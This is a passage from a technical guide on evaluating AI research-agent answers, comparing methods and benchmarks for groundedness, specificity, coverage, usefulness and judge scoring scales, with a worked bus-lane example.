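The complementary type has its own risk because it counts in the answer's favour. Kamelhar tested GSAR on FEVER, a public set of claims labelled by people as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. In a run of 200 claims, Claude Opus 4.7 classified 44% of those lacking information as complementary. GSAR accepted 100 of the 200 claims, compared with 18 when complementary claims counted as ungrounded. Kamelhar presents this as evidence for the fourth type, but it could equally mean that the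 system accepted claims with too little support. A later run of 1,000 claims doesn't settle the question, because Opus classified only 2.6% of the claims lacking information as complementary and the type made a difference of about two percentage points.

With GPT-5.4 as judge, GSAR also marked only 24% of the refuted claims as contradicted. RAGAS, an older method that calculates the share of supported statements, detected 63% with the same model, and HHEM, a small classifier trained on FEVER, detected all of them. The comparison disadvantages GSAR because any low score from the other two methods counted as a detection, but GSAR got no credit for refuted claims that it labeled ungrounded.

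The most important result for practical use comes from summaries in which a model had deliberately included errors, since real reports mix good and bad claims. Kamelhar had no human graders and used Claude Opus 4.7 to grade 50 of these summaries. The grades had a correlation of −0.24 with GSAR's scores, so a high score did not indicate that Opus considered a summary faithful. On single claims, the correlation was 0.53. Part of the explanation is that GPT-5.4 often marked statements such as "the passages do not mention X" as grounded. These statements are accurate, but enough of them can raise the score of a summary that also contains inventions. The four types are useful for deciding what to do about a claim, but the evidence for combining them into this score is much weaker.

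### Tracing a claim to the step where it went wrong

Many worker agents write intermediate texts before the final answer. They may take notes on each document, merge the notes into summaries and write the answer from those. An error can enter at any step, and a verifier that compares the answer with the original sources will find the error but not the step that introduced it.

VeriTrail, the system that Metropolitansky and Larson built, works backwards. It treats every text in the process as a point in a network, with links from each text to the texts that went into it. For each claim in the final answer, it performs the following loop:

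1. Collect the texts from which the worker wrote the answer.
2. Have a model select the sentences that strongly suggest the claim is true or false. Each sentence has a number, and VeriTrail discards any number that doesn't exist, so the model can't invent evidence.
3. Have a model decide whether the selected material fully supports the claim.
4. Move back to the texts behind the ones just checked, and repeat until reaching the original sources.

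If one stage of the work supports a claim but the stage before it doesn't, the error probably entered at the later stage. Suppose the bus-lane worker took notes first, and its note on source A reads "buses in the city are now much faster". Claim 2 has support in the notes but not in source A, so the worker made the error while taking notes. Claim 4 has no support even in the notes, so the worker added it while writing the answer. The developer would need to change the note-taking instructions to fix the first error and the writing instructions to fix the second.

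After an unsupported verdict, VeriTrail can continue to earlier texts in case it overlooked something. The search ends after a configurable number of consecutive unsupported verdicts. Metropolitansky and Larson tried several values for this setting using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers about 1,479 news articles.

| Search ends after | Unsupported claims caught: books | News | Objections that were right: books | News |
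|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unsupported verdict | 86.5% | 89.8% | 44.1% | 55.1% |
| Three in a row | 70.8% | 55.9% | 75.6% | 84.5% |

The first setting suits a system in which a person reviews the objections, and the second suits one in which each objection triggers expensive rework. With the first setting, balanced accuracy was 84.6% for books and 83.0% for news, where 50% is chance. A simpler method, which retrieved the passages most similar to each claim and had GPT-4o judge the claim against them, reached 76.5% and 74.0%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received a whole book or all the articles at once, reached 60.8% and 57.6%. Newer models may handle long texts better, so that gap could well have narrowed.

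VeriTrail only works if the system saves its intermediate texts. One process in the experiment produced more than 100,000 of them, and comparing each claim with all of them would have taken a great deal of computation. VeriTrail keeps the search practical by following only the relevant links.

### How well models judge support

All of these methods depend on a model correctly judging whether evidence supports a claim. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 1,719 tasks that relies on this judgment. Each task has a document of up to about 20,000 words, a request, and an instruction to use only that document. Judges decide whether the document supports everything in the response. They also disqualify responses that don't properly address the request, because a model could otherwise avoid errors by saying almost nothing. The 2024 version averaged the scores of three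 judges from different developers to limit self-preference.

In the 2025 version, Cheng and colleagues replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and slightly changed the prompt. To choose them, they compared several models with human ratings of 320 responses. The accuracy, precision and recall they report imply that people had rated 252 of the responses as grounded and 68 as not, and that the judges made the following errors:

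| Judge | Ungrounded responses accepted | Grounded responses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024 version) | 58 of 68 (85%) | 3 of 252 (1%) |
| GPT-4o (2024 version) | 48 of 68 (71%) | 29 of 252 (12%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024 version) | 49 of 68 (72%) | 54 of 252 (21%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025 version) | 35 of 68 (51%) | 42 of 252 (17%) |
| GPT-5 (2025 version) | 22 of 68 (32%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |

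The middle column gives the false-accept rate (the share of unsound answers that a verifier accepts), and the last column gives the false-reject rate (the share of sound answers that it rejects). The newer judges accept far fewer ungrounded responses, but GPT-5 also rejects more than a quarter of the grounded ones. The improvement doesn't show in overall accuracy because most of the responses were grounded. GPT-5 agreed with the human ratings on 72% of responses, while a judge that accepted everything would have agreed on 79%.

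Stricter judges probably also explain why the benchmark's top score fell from 83.6% at launch in December 2024 to 74.2% a year later, even though the models under test had generally improved.

The task is harder than judging one claim because a response may contain dozens, and a judge that overlooks a single unsupported claim gets the whole response wrong. This is a reason to check claims separately, though VeriTrail's figures suggest that doing so can produce many false objections. Stronger models have appeared since GPT-5, so these error rates may not hold for current models.

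Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with assessors from NIST, the US standards agency, on answers from 45 systems in the 2024 edition of TREC, a long-running series of tests for search technology. Both judged whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to each sentence. On 6,742 sentences that the assessors labelled from scratch, the two gave the same label 56% of the time. About 34% would have matched by chance, given how often each used the three labels.

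GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors. It found no support for 1,211 sentences, while the assessors found none for 2,338. On another 4,165 sentences, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before they decided, and agreement rose to 72%. The label may have helped them notice things, or they may have deferred to it. A developer who calibrates a verifier against human reviewers should therefore hide its verdict until they have given theirs.

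The assessors were not always right either. One sentence claimed that Taylor Swift had become "less naive and more discerning" in her relationships. The cited passage described her as "way less naive", which supports at least the first half, and GPT-4o chose partial support. The assessor chose no support, a label meant for passages that support no part of the sentence. When another person judged 537 sampled pairs of sentence and passage, their agreement was 0.27 with GPT-4o and 0.07 with the original assessors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both figures are low, so part of what looks like model error in such comparisons is disagreement about what counts as support.

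GPT-4o's labels still ranked the 45 systems in much the same order as the human labels, with a rank correlation above 0.79. Labeling errors partly cancel out when a benchmark averages over thousands of sentences, but not when a verifier has to accept or reject a single answer.

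## Specificity, coverage and usefulness

An answer can pass every groundedness check by giving almost no information. Suppose the worker had replied to the bus-lane question with "Journey times changed, the scheme cost money and some shops commented on it." The sources support all three claims, so the reply scores 100% for groundedness and contains no hallucination. On both criteria it beats the worker's actual answer, which scored 50% and included a fabrication.

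Chatbot developers ran into an extreme version of this problem. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) cites a program called GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". It scored 70% on sensibleness, a rating of whether a reply makes sense in context, beating some large dialogue models. The FACTS Grounding rule against responses that ignore the request would probably catch GenericBot, but it might miss the evasive bus-lane reply, which does touch on what the user asked about.

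Specificity, coverage and usefulness each penalise the evasive reply for a different reason. None of its claims contains a figure, so its specificity is 0/3. It omits the size of the change in journey times, the cost and the number of unhappy shops, so a strict judge of coverage would give it zero. Somebody deciding whether to build a second bus lane would learn nothing from it. However, each criterion has a gap. Specificity rewards precise claims even when they are invented, coverage ignores any good point missing from the verifier's list, and usefulness depends on the reader, whom the verifier usually can't see.

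### What counts as specific

Thoppilan and colleagues had people rate replies from LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, separately for specificity and groundedness. They counted a reply as specific if it belonged to its context. If someone says they love Eurovision, "Me too" scores 0 because it would fit almost any conversation, while "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" scores 1.

Specificity in this sense isn't enough for a research answer, because a reply can fit only one conversation and still contain very little information. In another LaMDA example, someone asks how to throw a ball, and the reply is to pick the ball up and then throw it. That reply counts as specific, and Thoppilan and colleagues added a third rating, interestingness, partly to distinguish such replies from better ones.

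They also defined two measures that differ only in what they divide by:

groundedness = replies with supported factual claims ÷ replies with factual claims

informativeness = replies with supported factual claims ÷ all replies

A chatbot that makes one well-supported claim in a hundred replies, and fills the other 99 with remarks such as "That's a great idea", has a groundedness of 100% and an informativeness of 1%. A verifier that reports only groundedness can't distinguish this chatbot from one that makes a hundred claims and supports them all.

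The simplest way to score specificity in the bus-lane answer is to count the claims that contain a figure. Claims 1, 3 and 4 do, and claim 2 ("Buses across the city got much faster") doesn't, so specificity is 3/4, or 75%. The invented figure in claim 4, an 8% rise in passenger numbers, raises this score. If the worker deleted that claim, specificity would fall to 2/3, or 67%.

In the LaMDA ratings, raters judged specificity only for replies they had already found sensible, and any other reply automatically got a "no". To fix this problem, a verifier could similarly count a claim as specific only if the evidence supports it. The bus-lane answer would then score 2/4, and deleting claim 4 would raise the score to 2/3 instead of lowering it. But the specificity score would no longer be separate from groundedness.

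Counting numbers is also a crude way to measure specificity. "The lane is closed to taxis" is precise but contains no number, and an answer can contain many numbers the reader doesn't need.

### Precision and the chance of error

A more specific claim can be wrong in more ways. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) opens with an example from December 2023, when ChatGPT gave three different birth dates for someone called Mark Bils: March 22, May 19 and August 15, all in 1958. The year was right. The paper argues that the model was biased toward the format of a full date over a shorter answer that was better grounded. *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (2024) also treats specificity and attribution to sources as competing goals.

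Most tests of factual knowledge can't detect this because they compare an answer with references at a single level of detail. Yona and colleagues therefore built GRANOLA, a set of 12,452 questions with correct answers in order from precise to vague. For the birthplace of Fiona Lewis, these are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. An answer is accurate if it matches any of them. It also gets a score for informativeness:

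informativeness = e^(−λ(i − 1))

where i is the position of the most precise answer that it matches, and λ sets how quickly the score falls as answers get vaguer. The first answer in the list always scores 1. An answer that matches nothing scores 0, as does "I don't know".

A language model wrote the vaguer answers, using short descriptions from the Wikidata database. In a check of 124 questions, all the answers were correct, but about 6% of cases were uninformative. Yona and colleagues call an answer trivial if someone could give it without knowing whom or what the question is about, such as "Earth" for a birthplace. This is also a good test for a verifier to use. For example, "The scheme cost money" is trivial because it would be true of almost any bus lane.

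A verifier that compares an answer with one precise reference is likely to reject a correct but vaguer answer. Yona and colleagues tested this with BLEURT, an older program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. Answers that matched the precise reference averaged 0.83, correct but vaguer answers averaged 0.28, and wrong answers averaged 0.26. A current language model would probably do better, but it still needs to be told which level of detail is acceptable.

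Yona and colleagues also tested a way for a model to back off to a vaguer answer when unsure. The model answers the same question several times, and a second step keeps what the answers have in common. The three dates for Bils become "1958", and if the answers share nothing meaningful, the result is "I don't know". With PaLM 2-M, a Google model of the time, ordinary answering produced errors on 50% of questions. Both backing off and telling the model to admit ignorance reduced this to between 35% and 37%. With backing off, the model said "I don't know" on about 7% of questions and gave a correct but vaguer answer on about 20%. When told to admit ignorance, it said "I don't know" on about 20% and gave a correct but vaguer answer on about 5%.

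These vaguer answers are also easier to guess. Yona and colleagues point out that someone could answer "Russia" for the birthplace of a person with a Russian-sounding name without knowing anything else about them. So part of the improvement may come from correct guesses, which a verifier with access to evidence could catch.

How vague a worker should make its claim depends on how much harm an error would do. Suppose the bus-lane worker had found a chart of passenger numbers with no figures on its axis. The worker is 95% sure that the numbers rose, 75% sure that they rose by between 5% and 10%, and 40% sure that they rose by 8%. Let each step towards vagueness multiply the value of a correct claim by 0.6, a λ of about 0.5.

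| Claim | Chance of being right | Value if right | Expected score if errors cost nothing | Expected score if an error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose by 8% | 40% | 1.00 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Rose by 5–10% | 75% | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Rose | 95% | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

If errors carry no penalty, the range is the best choice, and the exact figure is still better than the bare statement that numbers rose. If the penalty for an error equals the credit for a correct exact figure, the vaguest claim is best. GRANOLA's informativeness score doesn't penalise errors, since a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", so it makes sense only alongside accuracy. A verifier that scored only specificity would push the worker towards the first row of the table, and one that scored only groundedness would push it towards the last.

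The trade-off doesn't apply to every kind of detail. An exact figure makes a claim stronger and so harder to support, but a condition makes it weaker and so easier to support. Claim 2 would be much better as "Morning buses on route 12 got six minutes faster". This is more specific than "Buses across the city got much faster", and source A supports it. When a verifier finds that a claim goes beyond its source, it should suggest narrowing the claim before it suggests making it vaguer.

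### Scoring coverage point by point

To measure coverage, a verifier needs a list of what a good answer would contain. The usual method comes from the 2003 edition of the TREC search tests, where Ellen Voorhees introduced the term "nugget" for a fact that an assessor can mark as present or absent. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe how the 2024 edition applied the method to answers written by language models:

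1. Collect the documents that bear on the question.
2. List the facts that a good answer should contain, each in a few words.
3. Mark each fact as vital, meaning that an answer can't be good without it, or as okay, meaning that it is worth having.
4. Read each answer and decide whether it contains each fact fully, partly or not at all. The wording can differ as long as the meaning is the same.
5. Divide the number of facts that the answer fully contains by the number on the list.

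The main TREC score uses only the vital facts in the last step, and a partial match counts as nothing. Applied to the bus-lane answer, the method might give this:

| Needed point | Importance | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Morning journeys on route 12 got 15% shorter | Vital | Yes, claim 1 |
| The scheme cost $2.0 million | Vital | Yes, claim 3 |
| It went $0.4 million over budget | Okay | No |
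| 30 of 50 shops say they lost customers | Okay | No |

Coverage is 2/4, or 50%. The main TREC score would be 2/2, or 100%, because both missing points are optional. If the person who made the list had considered the shops vital, that score would be 2/3. A coverage score therefore depends heavily on judgments about importance that the score doesn't show.

Other methods replace the two labels with a finer scale. *CoverageBench* (2026) describes the pyramid method for judging summaries, which weights each point by how many human summaries include it. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes a similar idea from 2006, in which a point's importance depends on how many assessors consider it vital. Both use several people's judgments, which makes the results less arbitrary but more expensive to produce.

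The matching step needs rules as well. A judge prompt in *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) reserves "partial" for answers that have the core idea but lack a critical detail or condition. "The scheme went over budget", without an amount, would probably be "partial". An answer that contradicts a point gets "none", even if it is on the right subject. The prompt also forbids the judge from filling gaps with its own knowledge. Without this rule, a model that knows the full story may read the missing details into a vague answer.

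Writing the points as questions, as in *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), separates the information need ("What did the scheme cost?") from the answers that would meet it. This can keep a verifier from rejecting an acceptable answer when there is more than one. If one source includes the cost of repainting the road and another doesn't, either figure could count.

Coverage alone doesn't measure whether points are correct, so an agent could raise its score by inventing the points it hadn't found. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) gave a report credit for a point only if the report mentioned it correctly and grounded it in a citation.

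An answer can also miss a point for more than one reason. *CoverageBench* notes that if the search never finds a fact, the model that writes the answer cannot include it. The bus-lane worker had found all three sources, so it must have left out the overrun and the shops while writing. Telling it to search again would waste time.

### Who writes the list

For TREC 2024, NIST assessors wrote some lists from scratch, which took about two and a half hours per question. For other questions, they edited a draft by GPT-4o, which took about an hour. A third set was fully automatic. GPT-4o went through the relevant passages, updated its list after each batch, labelled the importance of every point and kept the first 20.

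The automatic lists were longer and more demanding. On questions where people had edited the drafts, GPT-4o's lists had about 18 points, of which it labelled 66% vital. The edited lists had about 14, with 61% vital. Cutting a list off at 20 points sometimes removed vital ones. *RAVine* (2025), a later evaluation method for search agents, allows up to 60 because lower limits distorted the scores.

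Pradeep and colleagues suspect that people who edit a draft stay close to it. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) therefore has an expert mark passages and note why they matter before any model is used. In an example about Mexico's avocado industry, the expert marks a passage on criminal groups. The method sorts points into those an answer must have, should have and should avoid. An answer loses credit for including points to avoid, such as errors and irrelevant material.

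Letting a model write the list can also inflate the coverage score. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) points out that a competent answering system can reproduce or approximate a list that a language model wrote. This can happen without cheating if both models miss the same points. Suppose the worker and the verifier both leave out the shops. The list then has three points instead of four, and the same answer, which covers two of them, scores 67% instead of 50%.

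Nobody will spend an hour on each list for a product that handles thousands of different questions, but a developer could have experts write lists for a sample of questions and check how much the automatic lists leave out.

### How automatic coverage scores compare with human ones

Pradeep and colleagues compared automatic and human scores for 45 sets of answers to 56 questions. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the sets in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table gives the results for the 36 questions where people had edited the list and matched the answers to it by hand.

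| What GPT-4o did | Agreement on systems' average scores | Average agreement within one question |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the list and matched the answers | 0.887 | 0.490 |
| Matched the answers to the human-edited list | Also strong | 0.662 |

Leaving ties aside, a correlation of 0.887 means the two methods put about 94% of pairs of systems in the same order. Within a single question, the fully automatic method agreed with people on only about 75% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. With a human-edited list, agreement was about 83%. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the automatic method can stand in for people when comparing systems but is inadequate for diagnosing individual answers, which is what a verifier has to do.

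The drop in agreement within a question suggests that the list matters a good deal. If people can do only one of the two jobs, they should probably write the list and leave the matching to a model. The 20 questions with fully manual lists showed the same pattern. Agreement on the systems' averages was lower for these questions, at 0.727, partly because the averages covered fewer questions.

GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors when it matched answers to the edited lists. It found a full match in 27% of cases and a partial match in 19%, while the assessors found 36% and 7%. Since partial matches score zero in the main score, GPT-4o gave lower coverage scores. In the same year's test of groundedness, GPT-4o was more lenient than NIST's assessors. A developer therefore can't calibrate a model on one criterion and assume it's equally strict on another. GPT-4o's strictness in matching may also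 come from the wording of the prompt, as Pradeep and colleagues acknowledge.

### Breadth and depth in expert rubrics

A list of facts works well for a question with a few sources. A long research report also has to connect its facts and explain what follows from them. *DRBench Pro* (2026) divides coverage into breadth, across different lines of research, and depth, along one line. For the bus lane, breadth would include journey times, cost and shops. Depth would mean examining one of these further, such as asking whether the six minutes came from the lane or from lighter traffic.

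*DRACO* (2026), the benchmark on which Microsoft measured Critique, has a separate rubric for each of its 100 research tasks. The average rubric has 39.3 criteria:

- 20.5 for factual accuracy
- 8.6 for breadth and depth of analysis
- 5.6 for presentation
- 4.8 for citations

The criteria for breadth and depth include combining sources, identifying trade-offs and giving practical guidance. A judge marks each weighted criterion as met or unmet. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of all positive weights. About one criterion in ten describes a fault and has a negative weight, so an answer that meets it loses points.

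Twenty-six specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, wrote the rubrics with help from a language model. One expert drafted each rubric in 45 to 60 minutes, and a second proposed changes. The developers then scored a report from Perplexity's own research agent. If it got more than 90%, they sent the task back because either the task was too easy or the rubric was too lenient. This happened to about 45% of tasks. Two more experts did a final review and returned about 10%. The process is thorough, but it tunes the difficulty of the rubrics to one company's product, which also came first in the results.

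DRACO scores breadth and depth separately, but its accuracy criteria also measure coverage. Most of them are facts that a report must state correctly, so a report fails the criterion whether it omits the fact or gets it wrong. The evasive bus-lane reply would therefore do badly on accuracy, despite its perfect groundedness. However, a low accuracy score could mean either errors or omissions, and the worker would have to respond to these in opposite ways.

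The separate scores did show a difference that was not visible in the total. Perplexity's agent scored 70.5% overall when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6, up from 67.2% on Opus 4.5. Its accuracy rose from 62.9% to 67.9%, but its score for breadth and depth fell from 73.1% to 66.0%. Opus 4.5 might therefore have been the better choice for a broad survey.

Any coverage score gives a worker a reason to write more, since an extra paragraph may contain a listed point. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) reports that scores generally rose with the length of the answer, even though TREC limited answers to 400 words. In DRACO, longer reports didn't necessarily do better. OpenAI's agent based on o3 wrote almost three times as much text as Perplexity's best system but scored lower, at 52.1%. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the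 effect of length. However, DRACO also deducts points for faults and scores presentation, so padding helps less than it would if the score only counted listed facts.

### Points that nobody listed

A worker may find something important that the list's author didn't think of. Suppose the bus-lane answer had added that source C relies on what shopkeepers said rather than on their till records. A careful reader would want to know this, but it wouldn't raise the coverage score because it isn't among the four points.

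In the RAGTIME track, assessors compared 24,399 report sentences with the listed points, and only 9,485 (39%) mentioned any of them. The other 61% may contain background, linking sentences, padding or valuable points that nobody had listed. The count doesn't separate these, so we can't tell from it how much good material went without credit.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers first split each request into smaller questions. One request about sport and society became nine, on subjects such as athletes' pay, inclusion and training. The organisers then drew facts from the documents and assigned each to a question, adding a new question when none fitted. An answer covers a question if it fully contains at least one of that question's facts. This reduces the penalty for choosing a different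 fact from the one the list's author had in mind, but it is generous, because a single sentence on athletes' pay can cover the whole subject.

This method can find points missing from the request only if they are in the documents. The four needed points for the bus lane all come from sources A, B and C, none of which covers whether more people took the bus. Anybody asking whether the lane "worked" would probably want to know that. A list made from the question, before anyone looked at the sources, would have included it, and the best available answer would then include the fact that the sources don't give passenger numbers.

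Once the fifth point is on the list, a judge that looks only for a statement about passenger numbers would count the invented 8% in claim 4 and wrongly raise coverage from 2/5 to 3/5. Under the RAGTIME rule, the claim would earn no credit because no source supports the figure. A verifier should therefore build its list from both the question and the evidence, and match only grounded claims against it.

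### Is usefulness a fifth quality?

Usefulness may be just a summary of the other criteria. In *ProcAgent*, Zahid, Biswas and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that watches people assemble furniture and answers their questions. Three GPT models scored its replies from 0 to 5 for factual consistency, correctness and helpfulness. Under the paper's definition of helpfulness, a reply can be consistent and correct but still unhelpful if it is vague, incomplete or doesn't say what to do next. Vagueness is a lack of specificity, incompleteness is a lack of coverage, and leaving out the next step is arguably a lack of coverage too.

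The scores are also consistent with the summary view. Zahid and colleagues tested seven versions of the assistant, which ranked in the same order by average helpfulness and by average correctness. But when the assistant could look through its camera before answering, helpfulness rose from 3.23 to 3.44 while factual consistency fell from 3.92 to 3.80. This makes sense, because the camera can show whether the user's table leg is straight and a manual can't. However, individual scores varied by more than a point, so differences this small may not mean much. The rankings could also match because the same judges gave all the scores and let one impression influence another.

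A better test uses an answer that does well on the other criteria but doesn't help the reader. Suppose the worker misread the bus-lane question and described how the city approved the lane, with the dates, votes and builder's name all correctly taken from council records.

| Answer | Groundedness | Specificity | Coverage | Usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worker's four claims | 2/4 | 3/4 | 2/4 | 3 |
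| The evasive reply | 3/3 | 0/3 | 0/4 | 1 |
| Accurate history of the approval | 100% | 100% | 0/4 | 1 |

Coverage catches the misreading, so this case doesn't yet require a fifth criterion. But coverage catches it only because the verifier took its list of needed points from the user's question. If the verifier had made the list from the council records that the worker collected, the history might have scored close to 100% for coverage as well. A usefulness score guards against that mistake. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* has a separate criterion for this, called Relevance & Focus. An answer that largely addresses a different question gets 0 on this criterion, however accurate its data, and a 0 on any criterion makes the answer's strict total 0.

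Differences between readers are harder to reduce to the other four criteria. A commuter deciding whether to switch to the bus gets most of what they need from claim 1. The city's treasurer needs the overrun, and a shopkeeper on the next street due for a bus lane needs source C. The worker's answer leaves both out. If the list stays the same, the answer has the same groundedness, specificity and coverage for all three people, but it might deserve a 4 for usefulness from the commuter and a 1 from the shopkeeper. A verifier can't identify which of them is asking from the question's wording alone.

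*DRACO* addresses this by adding context to its tasks, such as "As a buy-side analyst conducting due diligence…". It reports that Perplexity's research agent had succeeded more often when users supplied more context and a clear scope. Once the verifier knows who is asking, it can list the overrun as a point to cover for the treasurer and the shops as one for the shopkeeper, so most of the difference in usefulness can be scored as coverage. The rest is mainly whether that reader can follow the answer and act on it.

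Under LaMDA's definition, a reply was helpful only if its information was correct and the user considered it helpful. A verifier has to guess what the user would find helpful, and it will guess better if the worker's instructions, and not just the question, specify who the answer is for.

The worker's answer scores 3 for usefulness, assuming that the reader is an ordinary resident and that 1 means no help, 3 means partial help that the reader must check or complete, and 5 means the reader can act on the answer as it stands. The resident learns the journey time and the cost but also gets an exaggerated claim and an invented one. A stricter judge could defend a 2, since someone who repeated the 8% at a public meeting would be worse off than someone who had never read it. If the worker deleted claims 2 and 4, usefulness would probably rise, while coverage would stay at 2/4.

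### Do people and models agree about helpfulness?

The available comparisons mostly measure overall preference, and helpfulness is only part of that. In *CompareDR* (2026), people compared research reports without knowing which system had written them, and the paper's automatic evaluator agreed with 69 of their 80 preferences (86%). With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 92%. Zheng and colleagues (2023) found similar agreement for GPT-4 on shorter chatbot answers.

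Agreement was weaker on a harder test, in which *CompareDR* made controlled changes to reports and people confirmed the differences. The evaluator scored 64.2% on macro-F1, which weights each possible verdict equally, with the most favourable threshold for calling a tie. A simpler method scored 37.8%. The evaluator's largest advantage was in readability. A model may therefore be good at choosing the report that people prefer but poor at judging whether the report met their needs, since people can prefer a report because it is readable.

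Zahid and colleagues come closer to measuring helpfulness itself. All ten participants in their user study found the assistant's feedback clear and easy to act on, while the model judges gave the full system an average of 3.43 out of 5. But the participants and the judges didn't rate the same set of replies, so these results don't show which of them was more lenient. To find out, a developer would have to ask the people who requested the answers to score them for helpfulness, then compare those scores with the verifier's.

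## How the verifier arrives at a score

The bus-lane answer's mark of 3 out of 5 for usefulness depends on the verifier's design as well as on the answer. A verifier that could only pass or fail the answer could not have given it a middle mark. The mark may also change with the range of the scale, how the software reads the model's output, and how many criteria the model judges at once.

### Forms of verdict

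| Form | A verdict on the bus-lane answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail on each criterion | Groundedness: fail | Whether one claim lacked support or all four did |
| A scale with described levels | Usefulness: 3 out of 5 | Whether the answer was closer to a 2 or a 4 |
| A continuous number | Usefulness: 0.48 | What a reader could do with an answer at 0.48 |
| A choice between two answers | Better than the evasive reply | Whether either answer is good enough |

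Pass-or-fail scoring works best where a requirement has a definite answer. In one task from *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, a manufacturer reports a unit cost of 110 rupees, and only the appendix of another file explains that 7 rupees of this are not an operating cost. A yes-or-no check can settle whether an agent arrived at an operating cost of 103 rupees. Such a check is less suited to judging an argument, which can be partly sound. The benchmark therefore combines an average of 14.9 yes-or-no checks per task with five criteria that experts mark from 0 to 3.

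The benchmark describes each level of this scale. For Execution Precision, which covers calculations and other operations that the task required, the levels are roughly as follows:

| Mark | Description |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fundamental errors in the mathematics |
| 1 | Results off by 10% or more |
| 2 | Errors below 5%, consistent units, most steps shown |
| 3 | Every operation accurate, including edge cases and traps |

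Descriptions like these help judges agree on a score. If the bus-lane worker had reported that journeys got 12% shorter instead of 15%, its figure would be off by a fifth, which scores a 1. With only the labels "poor" and "adequate", one judge might give a 1 and another a 2.

The levels still leave gaps. A reported fall of 14% is off by about 7%, which is too much for a 2 and too little for a 1. Level 2 also combines several conditions, so judges must decide how to score an accurate answer that shows none of its steps. A developer can find such gaps by scoring a few dozen answers by hand before giving the scale to a model.

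Former consultants, not models, gave the marks in this benchmark. They wrote a reason for each mark, and a second expert compared it with the description of that mark. On some criteria, if the first expert gave a 0 but described a fault that belonged under 1, the second expert raised the mark. A verifier could make the same check with a second model call.

### Which scale agrees best with people

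In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items on three scales. The items came from six benchmarks and included chatbot answers, summaries and pairs of sentences to rate for similarity. Li and colleagues then compared the average human mark with the average model mark, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this measure falls when a judge ranks items as people do but marks them all a point lower.

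| Scale | Agreement between people and models | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but its lead over 0–100 was small and didn't hold for every task. Agreement was highest with 0–100 for sentence similarity and with 0–10 for chatbot answers. The model made more difference than the scale. On 0–5, GPT-4o reached 0.816 and the much smaller Mistral 7B reached 0.596.

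Li and colleagues let judges give fractional marks on all three scales, such as 3.7 out of 5, so their experiment compares the ranges of the scales, not the number of levels. They didn't test pass/fail or a 0–3 scale. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

The experiment also gives developers a reason not to change scales midway, since a 4 out of 5 and an 8 out of 10 from the same judge may not be equivalent. When a model scored chatbot answers on two different scales, its scores agreed at only about 0.74 on average after rescaling, compared with about 0.94 on sentence similarity.

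### The expected score

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a digit. Before each token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A judge that is about to give its mark might assign 50% to "4", 40% to "3" and 10% to "5". It usually prints the most likely mark, and the software ignores the other probabilities. The expected score uses them all:

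s = Σ k × p(k)

where k stands for each possible mark and p(k) for its probability. Two answers can get the same printed mark and different expected scores:

| | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Printed mark | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.7 |
| Second answer | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.2 |

For the first answer, the sum is 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.1 = 3.7. The printed mark doesn't show that the judge assigned a 3 nearly as much probability as a 4.

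The usual reference for this method is G-Eval, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the model first writes out the steps for judging a quality such as coherence. The software then reads the model's probability for each mark from 1 to 5, rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, uses them to calculate a weighted average of the marks, and divides the result by 5. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.2, not 0, which matters when setting a threshold.

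The calculation also works on finer scales. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses it with marks from 0 to 100 and gives the example of a judge that puts 60% probability on a mark of 30 and 40% on a mark of 40, for a score of 34.

An average can hide a judge's uncertainty. Suppose a judge can't tell whether the "15%" in claim 1 is a valid calculation or an invention, and puts half its probability on 5 and half on 1. The expected score is 3, the same as for an answer that clearly deserves a 3. A verifier should therefore report the spread of the probabilities along with the average, to show whether to recheck source A or improve the answer. The probabilities measure how likely the model is to print each score, not how likely that score is to be correct, so a judge can put 95% on a wrong score.

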